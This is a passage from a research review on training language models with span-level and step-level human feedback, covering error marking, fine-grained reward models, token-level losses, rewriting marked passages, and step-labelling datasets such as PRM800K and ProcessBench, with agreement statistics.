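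One radical suggestion is to collect marks from the user who asked the question. The user has already read the answer, so the developer would not have to pay raters to read it. However, a user who asked for a date because they didn't know it may not notice if the answer gets it wrong.

### Marks suggested by a model

A language model can also mark likely errors in advance, so that raters correct its marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used GPT-4 for this in the ESA protocol. Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but time per segment fell only from 58 to 52. Time per error fell mainly because there were more marks. GPT-4 supplied 1.51 per segment, and raters finished with 1.63, compared with 0.45 when they worked unaided.

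Expert MQM raters also saved little time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), correcting automatic marks took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese-to-English translations, and 2% less for English-to-German. Raters still have to read the text and spend time checking the suggested marks.

When a model marks errors first, raters may accept its marks and stop looking elsewhere. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this by planting nonsense that the model had not marked. Assisted raters marked it in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for unaided ESA raters. They also changed the model's suggestions at a steady rate throughout the task. They accepted 84% of suggestions just before a text with planted nonsense and 73% just after one, so they seem to have noticed when the model failed.

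These tests are reassuring about missed errors, at least obvious ones, but less informative about false alarms. A rater who sees a sound phrase already highlighted may decide that something must be wrong with it, and the planted cases would not reveal that. The correlation between two raters' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with assistance, but shared suggestions would increase agreement whether they were right or wrong. A developer could test for false alarms by highlighting some sound passages at random and counting how many of those highlights raters remove.

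Raters save more time by skipping texts in which the model finds no errors than by correcting its marks. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and raters left 88% of those unchanged. Giving all those segments a perfect score without human review would have reversed the order of only one pair of systems, so skipping them has little effect on rankings. The 12% that raters changed matter more for training, because they contain errors that people can see and the model cannot, and finding such errors is the main reason to pay people.

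Raters who were shown GPT-4's marks ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first, as did the ranking based on GPT-4's marks alone. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model, and suggest drawing the marks from two different models. Letting a chatbot suggest marks on its own answers would carry a similar risk, since it may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes.

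## Do marked passages train better language models?

Marking passages in long answers takes annotators little more effort than choosing the better answer. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how good the trained model is. Researchers have tried four main ways to use the marks: giving a separate reward for each kind of fault, lowering the probability of the marked words, converting written criticism into rewards for individual words, and rewriting the marked passages. In published comparisons, models trained with marked passages usually outperform those trained with whole-response feedback, but the methods compared tend to differ in other ways too.

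### A separate reward for each kind of fault

Wu and colleagues brought marked passages into reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, pairs ambiguous factual questions with source passages that contain the information needed to answer them. It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The team first trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to imitate human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then answered the other questions, and workers checked its answers for three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were false or that the source passages did not support; and missing information.

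Two workers who marked the same answer seldom chose the same boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false fact and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. The team therefore converted the marks into labels for sentences and parts of sentences, and trained one reward model per type of fault. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons. The factual model gives +1 or −1 to each full sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer.

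During reinforcement learning, token t receives the reward

r(t) = Σ wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)).

The sum covers every segment that ends at token t. Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j, and wₖ is that model's weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, calculated token by token. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

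Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The canal opened in 1896, after ten years of work," and the year is wrong. Both halves are relevant, so the comma and the full stop each get a reward of 0.3. The factual error reduces the reward at the full stop by 0.5, to −0.2. If this is the last sentence, 0.3 times the completeness score is also added at the full stop.

For comparison, the same workers judged all six pairs of four answers to each question, and the team trained an ordinary preference reward model on their choices. Annotators then compared the two resulting models on 200 test questions. They preferred the model trained on marks on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on preferences on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model trained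 on marks is better overall.

The evidence on particular faults is stronger. Annotators judged the answers of the model trained on marked passages more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in its answers. Preference training had made the starting model more factual but more prone to irrelevance and repetition. This pattern would be expected if a single score lets an improvement in one quality hide a decline in another.

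The difference may be partly due to how well the reward models learned. On new pairs, the preference model predicted the human choice 57.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, while the completeness model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are more ambiguous. But completeness is also a judgement of the whole answer, so its higher accuracy supports using separate criteria rather than marking passages. The question-answering experiment changed both the criteria and the location of the rewards, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

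Separate reward models also let a developer change the weight given to each one afterwards. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter but reduced the share of sentences that the factual model classified as free of errors from 86% to 76%. Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages.

### Lowering the probability of marked words

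A developer can also train on marked text directly, without a reward model. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, Training with Annotations, in *Learning from others' mistakes*. They used about 28,000 English-to-German and 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations, produced by many different systems, from the 2020 and 2021 WMT competitions. Professional translators had marked the errors and their severity under the MQM protocol. They trained a 602-million-parameter model for each language pair.

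The method divides each translation into three kinds of text:

- On text before the first error, the loss is −log p for each token, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Training raises that probability, as in ordinary imitation.
- On each marked error, the loss is −w log(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the whole marked passage and w is its severity (5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation). Training lowers the probability of the passage.
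- On unmarked text after the first error, the loss is zero. Once the model has learned to avoid the error, it should rarely need to continue from it.

Treating a marked passage as a unit helps when only part of it is wrong. Suppose a model writes "1896" as two tokens, "18" and "96", when the correct year is 1869. If it gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and then "96" a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of 0.45, and with w = 5 the loss is 2.99. Reducing the probability of "96" to 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.23 without changing "18". Training also acts mainly on "96", because the gradient for each token's raw score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is five times as large for "96" as for "18".

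Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others that used the same translations, along with one human reference translation per source text. The table shows two automatic measures of quality, MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better).

| Training method | English–German, MetricX | English–German, COMET | Chinese–English, MetricX | Chinese–English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
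| Imitate every translation | 3.16 | 0.491 | 4.09 | 0.271 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.56 | 0.442 | 4.06 | 0.113 |
| Imitate only error-free translations | 2.95 | 0.499 | 4.00 | 0.289 |
| Penalise any translation with an error as a whole | 3.16 | 0.485 | 3.99 | 0.284 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.88 | 0.513 | 3.97 | 0.290 |

Training with Annotations clearly beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learned from pairs of translations with different total error scores, but DPO was a weak baseline here. Most of the translations came from systems better than the model being trained, so copying them was useful, and DPO does not directly train a model to copy. In three of the seven DPO setups tested, the model became worse than it had been before training.

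Imitating only the error-free translations is a harder baseline to beat, and it requires just one yes-or-no judgement per translation. In English–German, Training with Annotations improved MetricX by 0.28 points over imitating everything, and this baseline achieved 0.21 points of that improvement. The remaining difference was statistically significant. In Chinese–English, the differences among the last three methods were small.

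The team also added the parts of the method one at a time, using the system translations without the references. In English–German, ignoring the marked words improved the MetricX score from 3.57 to 3.49, and penalising them improved it to 3.33. Ignoring everything after the first error produced the largest gain, to 2.94, but the same step made no improvement in Chinese–English. The location of the first error can therefore matter more than a complete set of marks, though apparently not in every language pair.

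The evaluation used automatic metrics and no human judges. MetricX was trained on the MQM scores from 2020 and 2021, so it may favour models trained on the same annotators' marks. COMET, which was not trained on those scores, also ranked Training with Annotations first in the table, though by a negligible margin in Chinese–English.

### Keeping the judgements and discarding the location

If the credit-assignment argument is right, feedback that locates the faults in a response should make training more effective than feedback that only indicates the response has faults. Researchers can test this by training on the same set of judgements with and without the locations.

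The earliest such test appears in *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020). Ten participants, most of them students of translation or interpreting, marked wrong words in German translations of TED talks. The researchers then continued training the translation model on about 1,000 of its own marked sentences, weighting each unmarked word +0.5 and each marked word −0.5. In a second version, they gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words the participant had marked. In a third, they marked words at random.

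The model began with a score of 23.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on random marks raised the score to 24.1, training on only the share of words marked raised it to 24.5, and training on the actual marks raised it to 24.6. The share, which omits the marks' locations, therefore gave 0.6 of the 0.7-point gain. The gap was a little wider on METEOR, a similar measure, where the model scored 43.8 without locations and 44.2 with them.

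Marks did better against full corrections. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, so to match the effort, the researchers also trained a model on a fifth of the corrected sentences, which scored 24.1. Three bilingual raters later compared translations from the model trained on marks with those from the original model, leaving out identical ones. They preferred the new model's translation in 43% of cases and the original's in 36%.

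Wu and colleagues ran a test with a very different result. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic continuations of web text, using an automatic classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. In the whole-text version, the model received 1 minus the final toxicity score at the end. In the sentence version, it received the fall in toxicity after each sentence. If the score is P₀ before the first sentence, P₁ after it and so on, the sentence rewards add up to

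(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ) = P₀ − Pₙ,

which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The two versions therefore paid the same total for the same text, apart from that constant, but at different points. The following table puts the result beside those from translation. For Zhang and colleagues, it shows the better of the two methods that used the marks without their locations.

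| Experiment | Measure | Before training | Without locations | With locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | BLEU (higher is better) | 23.9 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| WMT, English–German | MetricX (lower is better) | 4.20 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| WMT, Chinese–English | MetricX (lower is better) | 4.94 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Toxic text | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.130 | 0.081 |

Locating the faults made a large difference only for toxicity, where no person marked anything and the classifier that supplied the rewards also graded the results. It is hard to say why, because the experiments differ in so many ways. One possible reason is that the translation experiments trained on a fixed set of texts, most only about a sentence long, so scoring a text as a whole would wrongly penalise little good text. A 500-word chatbot answer contains much more good text that could be penalised. But the toxic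 continuations were also short, at no more than 48 tokens, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

### Turning written criticism into rewards

People often explain what is wrong with a text without marking it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, convert such criticism into rewards for individual tokens. The method has three stages:

1. An annotator writes a critique of a response and quotes the passages that support it, as good or poor. Each token in a good passage gets +1, each token in a poor one gets −1, and all others get 0.
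2. A reward model learns to write both the critique and the list of passages for new responses.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the resulting token rewards, with the same kind of penalty for drift as before.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the annotation instead of people. It first reasoned about the response, then wrote the critique and chose the passages. People checked 100 of the reward model's outputs per dataset and accepted 94% of them for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. One additional experiment on summaries used human feedback instead of GPT-4o's.

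The trained models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In the table, the summary score is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. The code score is the average percentage of problems solved on four tests. The question score comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of answers.

| Feedback used in training | Summaries | Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
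| Preference pairs, DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| One score per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| A label for each clause, sentence or block of code | 0.254 | 60.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o's marks, without reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o's marks, after reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |
| Human feedback | 0.286 | not tested | not tested |

Marks with reasoning did best on all three tasks, but finer feedback was not always better. Labeling every clause, sentence or block of code as correct or incorrect did slightly worse than giving one score per response. GPT-4o's marks without prior reasoning also did worse than a single score on code and on questions. Dense word-by-word labels, covering about 70% of tokens, did worse still, with a summary score of 0.196. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise from words that had little to do with quality.

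The comparison with a single score also changes the source of the feedback. For summaries and questions, the reward model behind the single score was trained on preference pairs already in the datasets, while the marks came from GPT-4o's detailed analysis. Some of the benefit may come from GPT-4o's knowledge, which could also have improved a single score. The human feedback avoids this problem, and its ROUGE-L score of 0.286, against 0.262, is the best sign in the study that people's own criticism is useful in this form. However, this is one result on short summaries, and ROUGE-L measures similarity to the reference rather than quality directly.

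The method worked even though the reward model reproduced GPT-4o's marks poorly. On the question data, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the words that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found only 22% of the words that GPT-4o had marked. Wang and colleagues argue that missed faults do less damage than false marks, because an unmarked token gets no reward, while a false mark pushes the model in the wrong direction. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro's marks matched professional translators' so poorly (an F1 of 0.19) that the researchers doubted whether reinforcement learning could rely on such marks, though today's models may do much better.

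### Rewriting the marked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues turned marked passages into preference pairs. They began with 277 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. Annotators marked 1,303 passages that they disliked, an average of 4.7 per response, and ticked their reasons. The model then received its response, the document and the annotator's feedback, and rewrote one disliked passage at a time from left to right.

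If a response a0 has three disliked passages, editing them one at a time produces a1, a2 and the final version a*. This gives the stepwise pairs (a0, a1), (a1, a2) and (a2, a*), with the later version in each pair counted as better. A developer could also use just the pair (a0, a*), the original and the full rewrite. The two texts in a stepwise pair are nearly identical, so comparing them in effect isolates one fault.

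The team trained the Llama model on each kind of pair, and four people compared the results on 40 new prompts. The team summarised their choices as Elo ratings, which chess players also use. They are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model judge based on GPT-4 also compared answers to 138 prompts.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
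|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the full rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain preferences between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

By the formula, a 169-point lead means the model trained on all stepwise edits would beat the one trained on plain preferences about 73% of the time. Its 22-point lead over the model trained on full rewrites means it would win only 53% of the time, and that lead was not statistically significant.

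The number of pairs explains little of the gain, since 277 stepwise pairs did almost as well as 1,303. Pairs from the first edits did noticeably worse than the same number of pairs from all stages, at least on the point estimates. The first edit always concerns the leftmost fault, so those pairs contain few examples of faults late in an answer, which may explain the difference.

The human ratings are also imprecise because they come from 263 comparisons among seven models, or about 12 per pair. The 95% confidence interval for the lead over plain preferences runs from 4 to 247 points, barely excluding zero. Detecting a 60-point difference between two models, like the one between plain preferences and first edits, would take about 270 independent comparisons of those two models alone. Detecting a 22-point difference would take about 2,000. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons and put the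 lead over plain preferences between 207 and 291 points, but its judgments may differ from people's.

### Marks or rewriting?

Even if the lead over plain preferences is real, it may come from the rewriting rather than the human marks. A rewritten response can be better than anything the model would produce on its first attempt, while plain preferences only offer a choice between two first attempts. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test rewriting without human marks, so Llama might have improved its answers just as much after a general instruction to fix them.

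Rewriting can produce preference pairs that look useful without any marks. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a language model revises responses to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging, and each original forms a preference pair with its revision. These pairs differed less in wording than pairs from the paper's other methods. But the reviser was generally stronger than the model in training, so it could find faults that the weaker model had missed, whereas the model in the Llama experiment had to revise its own work.

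Human marks may matter more when a model doesn't recognise its own errors. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) reports a pilot study in which a language model treated its own translations as correct and so failed to follow instructions to fix them. When it also received human error marks, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and people judged nearly 70% of those edits correct. The study used an older model and focused on translating specialised terms. Its results suggest that marks improve a model's revisions, but it didn't test whether training on such revisions produces a better model.

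Before training the model on any rewritten pairs, CH-Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate the full rewrites. The plain-preference baseline skipped this stage because it had no rewrites to imitate, which put it at a further disadvantage. Imitation alone left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377 compared with 1383, so it probably doesn't explain the lead on its own. It could still have prepared the model to learn more from the pairs that followed. A fairer baseline would first imitate the winning response in each pair.

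The amount of data matters too. The InstructGPT team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, compared with the 277 pairs here. Random errors in preferences cancel out only over many pairs, so a ranking of methods at 277 pairs may not hold at 30,000. Results from a small dataset are still relevant to developers who can afford only a few expert annotators.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same responses to rewrite under five conditions:

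- a general instruction to improve the response
- marks on random passages
- human marks without reasons
- human marks with reasons
- a human comment on the response as a whole, with no marks

Each version of the model would first imitate its own rewrites and then train on the same number of pairs. If the general instruction did as well as human marks, the gain would come from rewriting. If only the overall comment matched the marks, people's criticism would be useful, but marking its location would add nothing. The overall comment is especially relevant to choosing between holistic and span-level feedback, because it could be cheaper to collect than a set of marks and can cover omissions.

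When CH-Wang and colleagues applied standard DPO to stepwise edits, the model's output sometimes degenerated completely. They tried four loss functions on each kind of data. DPO worked best for plain preferences, and a variant suited to pairs of very similar texts worked best for all the rewritten pairs. They also point out that the training data always label an intermediate version as better than the one before it, although it may be worse, for example because its style has become inconsistent.

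### Larger trials in 2026

There seems to be no published replication of the rewriting experiment on a larger model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, reports the biggest recent trial of localised feedback, which used 125,528 real sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model read each user's next message to infer whether the user was satisfied with what the assistant had just done, so nobody marked passages. Of the messages that followed up on earlier work, it labelled 20.0% negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral.

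Each "span" in this method, Span-KTO, is the assistant's complete response to one request, so it is far longer than a highlighted sentence but shorter than a session. For each span, the method adds up the log-ratios between the probabilities from the model in training and from the starting model. Call the sum r, and let z be a running average of r over recent spans. The loss is

−λ σ(β(r − z)) for a positive span, and −λ σ(−β(r − z)) for a negative one,

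where λ and β set the strength of the training and λ can differ between positive and negative spans. Training therefore makes praised responses more probable and criticised ones less so, without needing pairs. Neutral spans get ordinary imitation.

Compared with imitating all the sessions, Span-KTO raised the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test. These are large gains from feedback that users had already given while working. But *The Verification Horizon* does not compare Span-KTO with preferences between whole responses or sessions. The nearest equivalent was imitating only the sessions that the labelling model had not judged failed or abandoned, which brought no significant gain.

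Giving criticised spans no weight in imitation training lowered the average score on three software tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while reducing their weight slightly, to 0.8, raised it to 44.4%. In the English–German translation experiment, though, ignoring marked words had helped. One possible reason for the difference is that a user who writes "no, revert it" may be objecting to one mistake in a long piece of otherwise sound work. Discarding the whole span would then lose the sound work too, which a more precise mark would avoid.

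Another result suggests that stronger models may gain less from detailed feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used written feedback from a language model acting as the expert to improve a reward model. With Qwen3-8B, showing the reward model examples of the feedback recovered about a third of the performance gap, and fine-tuning on the feedback recovered nearly all of it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, showing examples generally did no better than a well-written prompt.

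That study used written comments and scores, not marked passages, so its result applies to marks only by inference. A capable model may already detect most of the wordiness and poor organisation that annotators highlighted in Llama's answers. If so, marks would be most useful for faults the model cannot detect by itself, such as a wrong dose or a misread source, and annotators would need to know the subject to find them.

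## How people label the steps of a model's reasoning

Steps in a chain of reasoning build on earlier steps, so one mistake can make later steps wrong too, whereas a wrong date in an answer about the Suez Canal may not affect the other sentences. Anyone who collects step-level feedback therefore has to decide what counts as a correct step after an earlier mistake.

### The PRM800K protocol

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a language model wrote for MATH, a collection of school math competition problems. The team had trained the model to write each step on a new line, so the line breaks set the boundaries between steps.

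Labelers chose among three labels:

- A positive step is correct, easy to check and moves the solution forward.
- A neutral step is correct and reasonable but adds little, for example because it repeats the problem.
- A negative step is wrong, unreasonable or too hard to check.

The instructions allowed labelers about 30 seconds to check a step. If they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step negative even if it was true, because the model hadn't explained it well enough. In one published example, the model wrote that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but the right side equals 320,000, and the labeler marked the step negative.

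Most of the solutions that labelers saw had wrong final answers. The team picked "convincing" ones, which its current reward model scored highly, and retrained that model several times as labels came in. This directed labelers' time to mistakes that the reward model was missing. However, the labeled solutions are not a representative sample of the language model's work, and labelers had good reason to expect a mistake somewhere.

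To screen candidates, the team gave each one the same 30 solutions and required 75% agreement with its own labels. It later mixed in more solutions with known labels as a check. Both tests compare labelers with the researchers, so they would not reveal mistakes that both groups made.

In the main phase of the project, labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative, because Lightman and colleagues wanted a simple comparison between process and outcome supervision. Under this rule, step labels add only the location of the first mistake to the verdict that a solution is wrong. The rule also limits the labeling work, since a labeler who cannot rely on the final answer has to find the first mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong.

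### One mistake in six steps

Later steps are also hard to label consistently. Suppose a crate holds 12 trays of 15 eggs. A grocer throws away the 10% that are cracked, packs the rest in cartons of six and sells each carton for £2. The correct total is £54, but a model makes a subtraction error in step 3 and arrives at £56.

| Step | Judged on its own logic | Wrong if it builds on an error | Stop at the first error |
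|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 × 15 = 180 eggs. | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 10% of 180 is 18, so 18 are cracked. | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3. That leaves 180 − 18 = 172. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. 172 eggs fill 28 cartons, with 4 left over. | Correct | Wrong | No label |
| 5. Each carton sells for £2. | Correct | Correct | No label |
| 6. The grocer takes 28 × £2 = £56. | Correct | Wrong | No label |

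Step 4 divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Step 5 is true regardless of the earlier steps. Two labelers who followed the first and second rules would agree on four of the six labels, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33, even though both found the same single mistake.

Some projects choose the second rule. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of olympiad-level solutions, counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect, because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it holds. Labelers who stop at the first error don't have to choose between the rules, but they never reach a second, unrelated mistake. They also can't credit a model for recovering. If the model had written in step 4 that 172 doesn't divide by six, checked the subtraction and carried on with 162, it would have reached £54, but the labels would still end at step 3.

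Models often recover from their mistakes in longer tasks. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark mistakes in 50 failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as search engines. The annotators found 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run. The critical mistake in each run was the earliest one whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. The team therefore asks for the critical mistake instead of the first one, which is harder to identify because the annotator must judge what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected.

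### Finding the first error in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can find mistakes, uses the first-error rule for 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. Some solutions put several inferences in one paragraph and others started a new line after every fragment, so another model divided the text into steps of similar size without changing the wording.

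The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and lowered the quality of their labels. The team then gave them reference solutions, but still told them to check the model's steps one by one. Three experts labelled each of the model's solutions. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same label, and discarded the solution if no three did. It discarded about 30% of the solutions overall.

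The table shows how often the first three experts were unanimous on the solutions that the team kept.

| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions with no error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The average of these figures, weighted by the number of solutions, is about 66%. If the discarded solutions are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46%. That is low for mathematicians who had the reference solution, but the test is strict, since experts who chose neighbouring steps counted as disagreeing even if they had the same fault in mind. Experts who think a solution contains an error must also choose among many steps, while those who find no error all give the same answer, which helps explain the gap between the columns.

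Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also removes many of the mistakes that experts find hard to locate, so a model's accuracy on ProcessBench is probably higher than its accuracy on solutions in general.

### Science, medicine and agents

Labelling the steps of harder mathematics can take a lot of expert time. The 52 annotators of Hard2Verify, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps. Each solution went through three rounds of review after the first labelling. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The instructions also mention that when a proof overlooks a whole case, there is no step to mark. The same problem arises when people mark passages of text.

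Researchers have since collected step labels in other fields. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the first error in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Annotators who disagreed had up to two rounds in which they read one another's reasons and could change their label or rebut the others. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians checked reasoning about medical questions. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts label every action in 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, actions that depend on it count as harmful until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Qi and colleagues also labelled the critical error in 486 further runs, which covered programming and tool-based tasks such as customer service. For *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*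 (2025), three people judged whether each of 100 reasoning steps was socially biased.

| Material | Raters per item | Agreement | Items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first error | 3 to 5 | 66% unanimous, of those kept | About 30% |
| Science and logic, first error | 3 | 76% unanimous after discussion, of those kept | About 15% |
| Medicine, each step | 2 | 84.7% (kappa 0.69) | – |
| Agents, each action | 2 | 89.1% (kappa 0.77) | None; raters discussed disagreements |
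| Tool-based tasks, critical error | 3 | Kappa 0.91 | 1.8% |
| Programming, critical error | 3 | Kappa 0.67 | 8.1% |
| Biased or unbiased, each step | 3 | Kappa 0.61 | – |

All these kappas are higher than the 0.45 to 0.47 found for choices between two chatbot answers, but the projects' raters and categories differ too much to conclude that steps are easier to judge. The programming runs were about four times as long as the other tool-based runs (120 steps versus 29), which may partly explain why their annotators agreed less.

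Help from models may also have raised some of the agreement figures. The experts who labelled agents' actions saw official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. Their final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so they did not simply copy. But seeing the same suggestions can still inflate agreement, and may have done so when translation raters saw GPT-4's error marks. In the medical set, labels that a physician accepted from the system were counted as the physician's own. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, had a model draft all the annotations before two people finalised them, and reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. None of these projects seems to have measured how well the same people would agree without the models' help.

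### What carries over from essays

Essay raters' judgements are not independent when they come from the same person, and this plausibly applies to step labels too, although that is an inference. A labeler who misreads the egg problem will mislabel several steps for the same reason, and one who has just found an error may judge the next step more harshly. The first-error rule also makes the labels depend on each other. Six separate right-or-wrong labels could carry up to six bits of information, but the rule allows only seven results (a first error at one of six steps, or none), which carry at most 2.8 bits.

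A labeler's severity probably carries over to step labels too, but under the first-error rule a severe labeler also stops earlier. If step 2 of a proof uses "clearly" instead of giving an argument, a strict labeler marks it negative and never reaches the false equation in step 3, which a lenient labeler would have marked. According to the PRM800K instructions, such thresholds are personal. For example, when a model lists powers of two to find a pattern in their last digits, the early lines are positive, but somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the model is stalling and the label should change to neutral.

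Step size should affect agreement between labelers, much as the number of scale points does for essays. Suppose one labeler places a fault in line 7 and another places the same fault in line 8. They disagree if each line is a step, but agree if the two lines form one step. Larger steps make agreement look better, but they locate the error less precisely, and one false claim causes the whole step to be marked wrong. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different step sizes.

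Essay research is less useful for interpreting disagreement between people who label reasoning steps. Anyone can check that 180 − 18 = 172 is false, so one labeler with a calculator can correct four who did without. A sentence in an essay can seldom be wrong in that way. When essay raters differ, their average may be the best available definition of quality, but a majority of mathematicians can miss a mistake. Wiseman wanted to preserve the differences between his essay markers. Discussion between labelers is easier to defend for reasoning steps, because a labeler who changes their mind may have been shown a proof.

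The public standard works better for judging whether a step is true than whether it is useful. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which labels computer-use agents' actions, reports that redundant actions are considerably harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded, which the paper attributes to process judgments being more subjective. Agreement can still be high when the categories are clear. Three annotators in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether an agent's action served the user's task, after someone else had removed uninformative actions such as waiting.

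### Does knowing the answer sway the labels?

PRM800K's labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. The annotators of ProcessBench and Hard2Verify had full solutions. Seeing the answer or solution helps people catch mistakes, but it may also affect how they judge correct steps.

People think better of a decision if it turned out well, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, with only 20 participants in their first experiment. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of that experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with heart pain. He or his physician chose an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision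 1.78 on average if they learned that the operation had succeeded, and 0.68 if they learned that it had failed.

Most participants thought that the outcome should count, so they made no mistake by their own standards. But the outcome also affected the ratings of the 44 who said it should not count (1.71 against 0.96). Nobody judged the decision without knowing the outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the effect outside medicine too, in all four of the dilemmas it tested.

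A sensible operation can fail through bad luck, but a wrong final answer proves that some reasoning step is wrong or missing. A labeler who sees £56 where the answer is £54 is right to look again. However, knowing there must be a fault, the labeler may settle on a step that is clumsy but valid. A correct final answer is a much weaker guide to whether the steps are sound. In ProcessBench, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers contained a faulty step, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems, so a labeler who checks less carefully after seeing the right answer would miss the most errors on the hardest problems.

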